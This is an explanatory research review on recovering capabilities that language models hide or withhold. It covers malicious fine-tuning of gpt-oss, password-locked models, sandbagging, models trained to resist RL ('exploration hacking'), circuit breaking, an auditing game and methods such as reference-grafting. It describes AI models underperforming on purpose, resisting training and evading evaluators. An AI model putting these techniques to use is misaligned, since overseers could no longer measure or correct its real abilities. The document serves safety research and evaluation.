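The rankings probably differ because the tests measure different things. In OpenAI's own set, o3's lead came almost entirely from the two tests about faulty laboratory procedures. SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests mainly cover the knowledge needed for the work and have the model select from given answers, and gpt-oss was slightly ahead on both. On World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, o3 led by 7 points, or only about five of the 70 questions the test had at the time. These leads cancel out in the average.

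According to OpenAI, SecureBio's wider assessment also found that the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. This assessment included long biological-design problems, tasks for agents and manual probing by experts. The average of the four question sets alone would have suggested that the two models were equally capable.

SecureBio's tests also cast some doubt on how much the extra biology training helped. When the model had a browser, the training changed its scores on these tests by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7 points, whereas all four of OpenAI's own scores had gone up. The training may have helped mainly with the kinds of question it contained. But all these changes are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that the extra data added little.

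### Training for security

The released gpt-oss never refused the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained it with RL on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. The model had a command-line terminal and a web browser. The researchers kept professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish.

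The training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The security-trained model scored 3 points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

Most of the failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which may explain why more training on security tasks made so little difference. The browser rarely helped either. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced information that advanced the task only 4% of the time.

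Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT, training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3. In a second attempt, they had gpt-oss put the solutions into its own words first. Neither attempt improved its performance. They also had the model generate several possible next steps and pick the best one. None of these additional methods raised a score by more than 4 points.

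An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and the model tends to repeat its failures if α is below 1. If *p* were, hypothetically, 5%, a model would need 27 attempts for a 75% chance of at least one success with α at 1, but 729 (27²) with α at 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

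### Is the maximised score a ceiling?

The maximised scores show how much one well-equipped team gained, and another team might gain more. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective RL methods but acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have improved results by having a model delegate parts of a job to other agents.

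Missing knowledge may be another limit. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and RL on a few thousand problems can't easily teach a model facts it never saw. Training on the removed documents might add more than the second stage did, but the evidence is mixed, as the o4-mini results below show.

The small gains may also be specific to gpt-oss. OpenAI did not expect dramatic improvements, because the model had already been through extensive RL on a broad range of problems. A model with less of that training, such as GPT-4.1, might improve more.

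The outside review was important because OpenAI wanted to release the model and so had an interest in a low result. OpenAI reported that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days, which ruled out large changes to the training. METR's main remaining concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI judged the maximised model to be below "High", but not how far below.

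Testing a deliberately worsened model has since become part of proposed standards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers need to test a model's capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning before they release its weights. It also calls for the analysis to cover methods such as editing the weights and merging models, which a customer of a fine-tuning API can't use.

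On the one test that allows a rough comparison, switching to a newer model raised the score much more than further training did. SecureBio measured about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its molecular biology test in 2026, compared with 48.8% for the maximised gpt-oss. All the second-stage training, plus a browser, had raised gpt-oss's score on that test by less than 1 point. The comparison assumes that the test changed little between the two measurements.

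### What an API customer could reproduce

An API customer could imitate the first stage, though usually with SFT instead of RL. On a test like Gryphon, that stage would matter far more than anything else. If an API-tuned version still refused a fifth of the questions but answered the rest as well as OpenAI's refusal-free model, it would score 50% (0.8 × 62.5%), well below the maximised model but far above the expert baseline.

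The customer could also connect the tuned model to a browser. The refusal-free gpt-oss with browsing scored within 5 points of the maximised version on all four of OpenAI's biology tests, so a customer who matched it would have come close to the full effort's results. A real customer might do worse, because careless fine-tuning could weaken the model's reasoning or the browsing skill that OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss before its release.

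The extra biology training would be the hardest part to copy. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and a provider's screening might reject much of it. Customers also can't do RL with live tools through the services described earlier. But on these tests, the part that customers can't reproduce added the least.

SFT failed on security tasks, but RL made hardly any difference on them either, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT is the weaker method. It suggests that neither method could fix the model's general faults as an agent with the data available. Most API customers can use only SFT, so they could miss much more of a future model's capability if RL greatly improved it on security tasks.

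### The refusal-free o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues also gave the same compliance training to o4-mini, a closed model that customers could fine-tune, to test whether filtering the biological data had weakened gpt-oss. The two models are similar in general ability. On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI measured 81.4% for the released o4-mini and 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b. If the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology, because gpt-oss had seen only about half as much biological material.

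The model trained on unfiltered data did not do noticeably better than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not get quick gains by giving gpt-oss more biological material. But they had no version of gpt-oss trained on the unfiltered data, so other differences between the two models could have hidden an effect of that data.

METR reports that OpenAI not only removed o4-mini's refusals but also applied the full malicious fine-tuning method to it for an early draft of the study, and shared transcripts of the resulting model's tests with reviewers.

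That more heavily trained version could have been added to the comparison suggested earlier between an API-tuned o4-mini and OpenAI's helpful-only one. The gap between it and the API-tuned model would have reflected both the API-tuned model's lack of practice on hazardous tasks and any faults in how its refusals were removed.

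## Can a few demonstrations restore a hidden skill?

After its extra training, gpt-oss scored only slightly higher on hazardous biology than it had after its refusals were removed. Either the model was capable of little more, or the training failed to bring out what it could do. Wallace and colleagues couldn't tell which, because nobody knew the model's full capability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. Their password-locked models do well at a task when a password is in the prompt and poorly when it isn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can try to restore the skill without the password and measure how much comes back.

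### Building a locked model

The method starts with two "policies", which here just means sources of answers. The strong policy is a capable model that the researchers have fine-tuned to be as good as possible at the task. The weak policy is a much less capable model. The researchers train it to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often makes no real attempt at the task. They then take a fresh copy of the capable model and train it with SFT on the dataset

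D = {(x, y) : y ~ weak(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y ~ strong(x)}

Here x is a problem, y is the answer the model should learn to give, p is the password, and ~ means "sampled from". The first set pairs plain problems with weak answers. The second puts the password before and after each problem and pairs it with a strong answer. Both sets contain the same kinds of problem, so only the password indicates which policy the model should imitate.

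The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish. This taught the model to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd text around a problem.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. One was solving code problems from two public collections, limited to problems that GPT-4 could solve. In the critique task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a program into which GPT-4 had inserted a mistake. An answer passed if its meaning was close enough to GPT-4's own explanation. The other two were competition maths and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

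| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations used to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

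They used 40% of the problems to lock the model, 30% to try to unlock it, 20% to test the result, and the remaining 10% to train the weak model. A model that did well after unlocking therefore couldn't have memorised the test answers.

### Unlocking with good demonstrations

SFT on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Training on 512 demonstrations wasn't much better than training on four. MMLU was the exception, needing a few hundred demonstrations to recover most of the performance. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. The answer to an MMLU question is one of four letters, which a model can memorise without changing how it approaches other questions.

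"A single demonstration" understates the training, because the model went through that example hundreds of times. The researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept whichever number gave the best average test score. The same amount of training with 10 examples, the minimum for OpenAI's service, would take about 26 to 102 epochs, whereas Fraser and colleagues trained their models for five. Choosing the best number of passes also requires a set of marked answers.

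On code critiques, the model never reached the score it got with the password, however many of GPT-4's critiques it was trained on. The strong policy for this task had been trained with a form of RL as well as SFT, and it wrote better critiques than SFT on GPT-4's critiques could produce. When the researchers trained the locked model on the strong policy's critiques instead, it came very close to its full score, so the shortfall came from the demonstrations. GPT-4's critiques were correct by definition, since they were the standard for marking, but the smaller model probably couldn't imitate them well.

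When experts write demonstrations for a model they don't fully understand, a correct answer can still be a poor example to learn from if the model would reach it by a different route. The risk is greater with reasoning models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models often develop their own styles of reasoning, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt.

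### Demonstrations from a weaker model

A tester might only have demonstrations from a person or model less skilled than the model under test. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this case by training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta that makes many mistakes on these tasks. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

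SFT rewards a model for matching its examples, including the wrong ones. A model that matched Llama 7B perfectly would get the same score as Llama 7B. The locked models did somewhat better, probably because another model's particular mistakes are hard to imitate, while correct answers follow patterns the locked model has already learned. Other researchers have called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation. It helps, but the teacher's level still limits the result.

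Greenblatt and colleagues applied this finding to a real evaluation. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024 for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had a hidden skill that the earlier version lacked, this training would have moved its performance towards the earlier version's level. A low score after such training is therefore weaker evidence that the skill is absent than a low score after training on expert answers. This criticism of the method doesn't suggest that Claude 3 was hiding anything.

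This difficulty is worse for an outsider with a fine-tuning API. Anthropic had a fairly capable earlier model that it could get to attempt the tasks. An outsider who can't find an expert must write their own answers or take them from an open model, and the tuned score may then reflect the quality of those answers more than the closed model's ability.

### Does unlocking one subject unlock others?

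Good demonstrations may exist for some problems and not for others, so it matters whether training on one kind of problem also restores performance on other kinds. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on the rest. Training on one branch of maths, such as algebra, or on one level of difficulty restored performance across maths. A model locked on both code and maths regained both skills after training on either. On MMLU, transfer was usually good but varied by subject.

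They then tried to make transfer harder by giving each subject its own password. A model might need one password to do well at biology and another to do well at law, yet training it on biology still tended to restore its performance in law. One explanation they offer is that models learn "give the right answer" more naturally from the demonstrations than "give the right answer in biology". However, the separate locks were also of lower quality, since the models did better without the passwords and worse with them.

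The internal activity of password-locked models supports the idea of a single general switch. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared this activity with and without the password. The difference gave them a direction in the model's internal space. Along it, one small model was at −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved the model gradually from the first position to the second, its accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way across, then jumped. A direction found with primary-school science questions also restored withheld answers to WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge.

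A lock of this kind depends little on the subject it hides, which would explain why a lesson in one subject can unlock another. A sharp threshold would explain why a small amount of training can be enough. These explanations are inferences, because Le and colleagues edited the models' activity directly and didn't study demonstrations. They also found that the direction differs according to how a model came to underperform. The direction for models trained to underperform with SFT did not work on models prompted to underperform, and RL produced another direction.

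The most useful transfer for an API tester would be from subjects where the model already performs normally to the one where it doesn't, because the tester could then restore a hazardous skill with harmless demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out when they locked a model, then trained the model on that subject. They describe this as not very effective, although their appendix reports that it took about as many demonstrations as with an ordinary locked model. The lock had spread to the subject they left out, so training on that subject did not make the model easier to unlock.

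Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, effectively ran a cleaner test. They made two locked models from Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on "capture the flag" hacking challenges that require tools. One demonstration of a graduate-level science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on tasks where it wasn't underperforming barely improved its hacking score. For example, a demonstration from a set of reasoning puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged.

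So transfer seems to depend on whether the training contradicts the model's habit of underperforming. Cedar's demonstrations contradicted its habit of giving weak answers, and the correction spread. Oak wasn't underperforming on purpose on the puzzles, so puzzle demonstrations could improve its puzzle-solving without contradicting what it had learned to do on hacking challenges. A model that hides only its most dangerous skill would resemble Oak, and training it on harmless tasks would be a poor way to find that skill.

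### Rewards in place of demonstrations

If nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one, reinforcement learning is the natural alternative to demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several methods, and expert iteration is the easiest to follow. In each round, the locked model attempts 640 problems without the password. The researchers train it on the best 64 answers, then use the improved model in the next round. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 attempts.

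This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did much worse on maths, because the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at competition maths that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution.

Rough arithmetic shows why the starting level matters so much. If the locked model gets 10% of its answers right, 640 attempts yield about 64 correct answers, just enough to fill the round's training set. If it gets 0.1% right, about half of the rounds will have no correct answers. In those rounds, the training set consists of wrong answers picked at random, and the model learns nothing useful from them. In an extreme version of the experiment, the locked model produced random text instead of imitating a weak model, and RL couldn't get started.

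A few mediocre demonstrations can give RL the start it needs to restore a hidden skill. The researchers first trained some locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, a weak model, though better than Pythia-1B, and then used RL. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with RL alone. This combination would suit a tester who has no expert demonstrations, but OpenAI's service didn't let customers apply both methods to the same model.

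The reward also has to measure the right thing. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail mark for code with a rating from GPT-3.5, the models learned slightly faster at first, but their code later got worse because the highest-rated answers weren't always correct.

### How realistic are the locks?

All these models learned their skill before they learned to hide it. Since fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, the hiding may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on toy models with 18 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch. The models had to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. The strong policy applied all of them correctly, while the weak policy treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the numbers unchanged.

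Some of the toy models learned the task and were then locked with SFT. Others were trained on the locking dataset from the start, so they had never been unlocked. The second group needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level, and models locked with more SFT data were also harder to unlock. But a small number of demonstrations still unlocked all of them. Refusals are closer to the first case, which was easier to unlock, because developers usually train them into a model that already has its knowledge.

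Other evidence suggests that the standard lock is fragile. Training a locked model on the weak policy's own answers should have had no effect, since the model was already imitating them, yet it slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) password-locked a newer model so that it withheld the harder flaws it found in software. After some training on ordinary chat, it reported about a third of them. The same training reduced the share found by the original, never-locked model from about 70% to about a third. The chat training had in effect removed the lock, and the locked model still fell short of 70% because the training itself had damaged its ability.

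Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why real hidden skills might be harder to restore. A real model's performance could depend on its circumstances in far more complicated ways than the locked model's simple password rule. A real model might also have to learn for the first time what a good answer looks like, whereas the locked model was trained on many examples of itself doing the task well, so good answers are close to what it would otherwise produce. Finally, a real model's poor answers might include fewer lucky successes for RL to reinforce than in these experiments, where the weak policy had learned to imitate the strong one.

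Greenblatt and Roger also did not try to make the locks resist training. A dishonest developer could, for example by building a model that loses its abilities when fine-tuned. Later researchers have trained models specifically to withstand RL, as in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The locked models also had no motive for underperforming. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Roger did this work, considers it unlikely that the models really understood that they were sandbagging, but thinks they might still be an acceptable analogy for models that sandbag intentionally (*Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*).

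### Willingness and skill

In these experiments, one demonstration could restore most of a hidden skill, but it showed the model how to do the task on which the researchers then tested it. The examples that testers use to remove refusals mostly show a model agreeing to many kinds of requests. A model can learn to agree without changing the quality of its answers, so even a few hundred of these examples in an API tuning job may not restore a hidden skill.

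Taylor and colleagues tested both kinds of training on Cedar and Oak. To demonstrate the task, they trained the models on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model for many passes and kept the best result. To make the models willing, they trained them to answer harmful requests helpfully, which they call anti-refusal training.

| Training data | Cedar (underperforms on many tasks) | Oak (underperforms only on hacking challenges) |
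|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Rose above its score with the password | Hacking score rose by 35 points (13 with the password) |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost no gain in hacking |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No improvement, and most scores fell | No improvement, and most scores fell |

Anti-refusal training quickly cut refusals to almost zero, but it didn't unlock any hidden skill. Trying other training settings afterwards made no real difference.

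Earlier research was more hopeful. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also hid skills behind passwords and compared ways of recovering them. According to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter's team found that prompting and fine-tuning could restore a hidden skill, that steering (adding a fixed push to the model's internal activity) could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code. Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning. Their verdict on steering now looks too broad. Le and colleagues set the internal position to its unlocked value instead of just pushing towards it, and recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the models Hofstätter's team had released, and 44% on a third. An API customer can't do this, since it requires the weights.

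Hofstätter and colleagues also used anti-refusal training to unlock models, as did Benton and colleagues in 2024. Taylor and colleagues think the choice of examples is probably the reason. The earlier researchers wanted to remove the underperformance by any means, so they often used compliance examples that closely resembled the test questions and were nearly demonstrations of the task. The locks also differed. Cedar had learned to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, which is more thorough imitation than copying its answers. Nobody has varied the examples and the locks separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

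If closeness to the test matters most, an API tester should choose examples of compliance from the same field as the hazardous test, with correct answers that are as expert as possible. A provider's data screening is also most likely to reject these examples. For the most dangerous tasks, they may not exist, because only a handful of specialists could write them. For open-ended research, Taylor and colleagues note that it may be infeasible to produce a reference answer.

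None of this need matter for an ordinary model that only refuses. Once the refusals are removed, there is no reason to expect it to underperform deliberately, so its score reflects its ability minus any damage from the tuning. The gpt-oss results are consistent with this. After the refusals were removed, training on biology tasks, which might have exposed a hidden skill, added little.

Comparing an API-tuned model with a helpful-only version can miss dangerous ability if the original model both refuses and underperforms. Suppose a model could score 60% on a hazardous test but, whenever it agrees to answer, performs like a weaker model that scores 35%. An outsider removes its refusals through an API and gets 35%, as does the developer after training a helpful-only version on general examples of compliance. The recovered share would be 1 and the refusal count would be zero, but both would have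 missed 25 percentage points of ability. Agreement between the two versions can therefore rule out leftover refusals, but not a skill that neither kind of compliance training reaches.

Adding a few demonstrations of the task would be a reasonable precaution, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Oak gained 35 points from its one demonstration, although the password added only 13, so more than half of the gain can't have come from removing the lock. Oak had been underperforming partly by writing its tool commands in the wrong format, and the demonstration showed it both the right format and an example of good play. Models with no hidden skill improved too. Several that had been losing at noughts and crosses won almost every game after seeing one demonstration, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence. A tester who trains on the task may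 get the higher score that a cautious assessment needs, without finding out whether the model had been hiding the skill or had just learned it.

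## When does a hidden skill survive training?

SFT trains a model on good answers from an outside source, but RL can only reinforce the model's own attempts. A model could therefore keep a skill hidden during RL by never making a good attempt.

### What RL can and can't reinforce

The mathematics is clearest in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RL for reasoning models. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

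advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If one attempt succeeds, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The only remaining training signal is then a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is unrelated to the task.

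If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, it would solve about 1 − 0.9^8 = 57% of the problems at least once and learn something from them. A model that succeeds in only 0.1% of its attempts would learn from about 1 − 0.999^8 = 0.8% of the problems, or eight in 1,000. It would need about 840 attempts per problem to have the same 57% chance of at least one success.

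Partial credit helps because failed attempts can then earn different rewards. If one faulty program passes two of six tests and another passes none, the algorithm can favour the better one.

A low success rate usually means the model lacks the skill, but in exploration hacking the model has the skill and avoids the attempts that would earn a high reward. Its reward may stay flat, as it would for a model that can't learn the task. A subtler model could let its reward rise and then level off just below a danger threshold, so that training seems to have worked.

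Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a sandbagging model does badly on purpose, whereas in most other cases of misalignment the model scores at least as well as a well-behaved one would. This should make sandbagging easier to train away, since RL rewards any good attempt the model makes. A model that could always solve a problem but held back 90% of the time would still have the 10% success rate in the example. It would have to hold back 99.9% of the time to keep successes out of more than 99% of its groups.

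### Models trained to resist RL

*Exploration Hacking* tested whether a model can be that consistent. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used GRPO to try to restore the skill. Some versions always underperformed. Others underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation, so the researchers could use other prompts to confirm that the skill was still there.

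| Task | When the model underperformed | After RL | After SFT on good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | Always | Stayed well below its original level for over 500 steps | Not reported |
| WMDP biology | Always | Rose from 25% to over 50% with one strategy, stayed flat with another | Not reported |
| WMDP biology with a search tool | In apparent evaluations | Accuracy fell | Rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps |
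| BigCodeBench (general programming) | In apparent evaluations | Little change from about 20% after strong training to underperform; two to three times the starting score after weak training | Matched its normal performance, about 65%, in 80–100 steps |

On the plain biology questions, whether RL raised accuracy depended more on the type of strategy than on how reliably the model followed it. One version chose wrong answers 95% of the time, and RL roughly doubled its accuracy. Another version followed a fixed rule, unrelated to the question's content, only 80% of the time, yet RL didn't improve its accuracy.

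The researchers' explanation is that a fixed rule produces the same answer in every attempt, so the whole group gets the same reward. This may be incomplete, because if the model had broken its rule at random 20% of the time, 59% of its groups of four would have contained at least one exception. The exceptions may have clustered on particular questions, or RL may have reinforced the rule whenever it happened to give the right answer. With groups of eight, the fixed rule usually held, but in one run it broke down after about 500 steps.

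The experiment with the search tool imitated the biology training that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss. RL rewarded the model for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for using the tool. In apparent evaluations, the model learned to search more often but answered fewer questions correctly, while its accuracy improved elsewhere. A developer who tracked only how often the model searched would have thought the training was working. However, the model was hiding a fairly small part of its ability, since it still answered 80% of the questions correctly before RL.

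Resistance also took deliberate training. When the researchers simply told the model to underperform on KernelBench, RL restored its original performance within 100 steps. Even with training, they needed many attempts to build models that resisted reliably and behaved normally elsewhere. They used one family of fairly small models and one implementation of GRPO, so a stronger RL method might have recovered more.

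SFT got around the resistance because it didn't rely on the model's own attempts. For the search task, *Exploration Hacking* used 2,560 good examples, half of which included the evaluation cue. For BigCodeBench, it used only high-scoring examples from a smaller Qwen model. This suggests that a weaker teacher can be enough if someone can check its work. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on a weak teacher's answers without removing the mistakes, the models often stayed far below full performance. *Exploration Hacking* describes its SFT result as a basic check, because good examples may not exist for the most dangerous tasks.

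### Weak examples followed by RL

Working with password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few mediocre examples can prepare a model for RL. Ryd and colleagues study this kind of training in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes the method as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations followed by RL.

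The advantage formula shows why the order matters. The demonstrations only have to disrupt the model's underperformance enough for some attempts to succeed, and RL can then reinforce the best ones. If a few weak examples raised the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success would rise from under 1% to 57%.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a model given this kind of training might do well on tasks it recognises as training, such as those with easily checked answers, and keep sandbagging on others. High scores during training wouldn't then guarantee high scores afterwards. The same concern applies to SFT alone. The models in *Exploration Hacking* were selective in a simpler way, learning from RL in one context while resisting it in another.

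### An auditing game with five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also tested whether people could work this out without being told. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The other three weren't, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed weak for its size.

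In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train them on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger Claude model. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
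|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Its estimates may exaggerate its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded high numbers, but the team still judged most of the models incorrectly.

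Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to imitate the mistakes of a real weaker model, while the honest models' habits looked like signs of deception. Even Yew's ordinary errors seemed suspicious to a team that expected a stronger model. Changing the prompt also failed. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, some unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

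The most successful method in the first phase was the deception probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The team trained its probes on examples in which a model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also caused high readings, and the probes didn't work on Oak. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

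In the second phase, fine-tuning on single demonstrations raised Cedar's scores enough to convince the team that Cedar was sandbagging. Only a hacking demonstration worked on Oak, and the team ran out of time to train Oak on one. The team therefore lowered its estimate of the likelihood that Oak was sandbagging, and missed that it was.

Training also caused false alarms. Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond rose by 10 points after training on one demonstration, so the blue team continued to suspect Baobab. But a reference model that the team knew to be honest also gained 10 points on one group of reasoning puzzles, so a gain of that size can't show that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested task without waiting for proof of sandbagging.

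Detection was much easier in *Exploration Hacking*, where a separate model that read only the final outputs could reliably tell the deliberate underperformers from smaller Qwen models that lacked the skill. The difference probably comes from how the researchers produced the poor answers. Oak and Cedar copied a real weak model, whereas the coding and search-tool models in *Exploration Hacking* learned from a larger model that had been told to invent mistakes. In a practice round of the auditing game, the blue team also found models trained from such instructions easier to catch. With only ten models across both rounds and one blue team, the game can't give a reliable error rate for any method.

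### Adding noise to the weights

Some other methods change a model's weights or internal activity directly. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed making small random changes to the weights. These changes should make an ordinary model worse, but they might improve a sandbagging model by disrupting its underperformance before they damage the skill.

Adding noise has done poorly on models trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't. Picking the best of many variable scores tends to push the ratio up, so a small rise is weak evidence that any one model is sandbagging. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that had only been told to sandbag. Le and colleagues found that noise closed 0–3% of the gap in eleven password-locked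 models.

In *Exploration Hacking*, moderate noise temporarily raised the coding model's score in what looked like evaluations, while its score elsewhere steadily fell. This could alert a developer to hidden skill, but it wouldn't show how much the model could do.

### Reference-grafting and its limits

Reference-grafting, which Le and colleagues described in August 2026, makes a more precise change. It starts from a few examples of the model answering honestly and a few of it sandbagging. The average difference between its internal states in the two cases gives a direction, *v*, with a length of 1. The average position of the honest states along that direction is *t*. While the model is running, the method replaces its state *h* with

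h − (h · v)v + t v

The subtraction removes the state's current position along *v*, and the last term replaces it with the honest position. The edit changes nothing else in the state at that layer and is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

Le and colleagues made this edit at up to five layers in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average recovered share for each model was between 0.94 and 1.01, compared with 0.90 to 1.03 for fine-tuning. They tested two models with fewer examples, and two honest and two sandbagging examples were enough to recover nearly all of the gap. The method also worked on models that had learned through RL to choose wrong answers when they saw a sign that they were being evaluated.

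It is hard to get honest examples from a model that never behaves honestly when it matters. The examples can come from a harmless subject, but not from a model that underperforms for a different reason. Le and colleagues recovered about 90% of the performance gap on hazardous knowledge by using school science answers unlocked by the password. They recovered only about 28% when they built the honest reference without the password.

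Hidden skills were also harder to recover in longer answers. Grafting recovered nearly all of the hidden skill in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in a general model, whose normal coding also got worse. In another experiment, RL had spread the underperformance across a whole written answer instead of a single choice, and in three of four runs, no edit restored the skill without damaging the text.

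The most resistant models had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of training that pushes a model's internal states away from their usual values. Le and colleagues applied it to a password-locked model so that it took effect only without the password. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 points of the original model's. Without it, grafting recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning closed no more than 19% of the gap. So a hidden skill can survive both SFT and RL if someone deliberately protects it. This result comes from only four runs on multiple-choice questions, and ordinary refusal training is unlikely to produce this protection by accident.

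Tan and colleagues' explanation is that in most sandbagging models, early layers encode an intention to underperform, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit between those two points can restore the honest answer. A single edit closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a circuit-broken model, many layers keep rewriting the whole state, so there is no single point to edit.

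Context grafting did unlock the circuit-broken models. It inserts the internal traces that the password would have left in the model's attention. In theory, this is equivalent to typing the password, so complete recovery with the real password is unsurprising. But a wrong password in the same format worked just as well. An auditor might therefore need only a password in the right format, though they would first have to suspect that the model had one.

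### What an API customer can use

Probes, noise and both kinds of grafting require access to the weights or internal activity, so API customers can't use them. They can read transcripts, change prompts and train the model within the limits of the service. In the auditing game, reading transcripts and changing prompts misled the blue team most.

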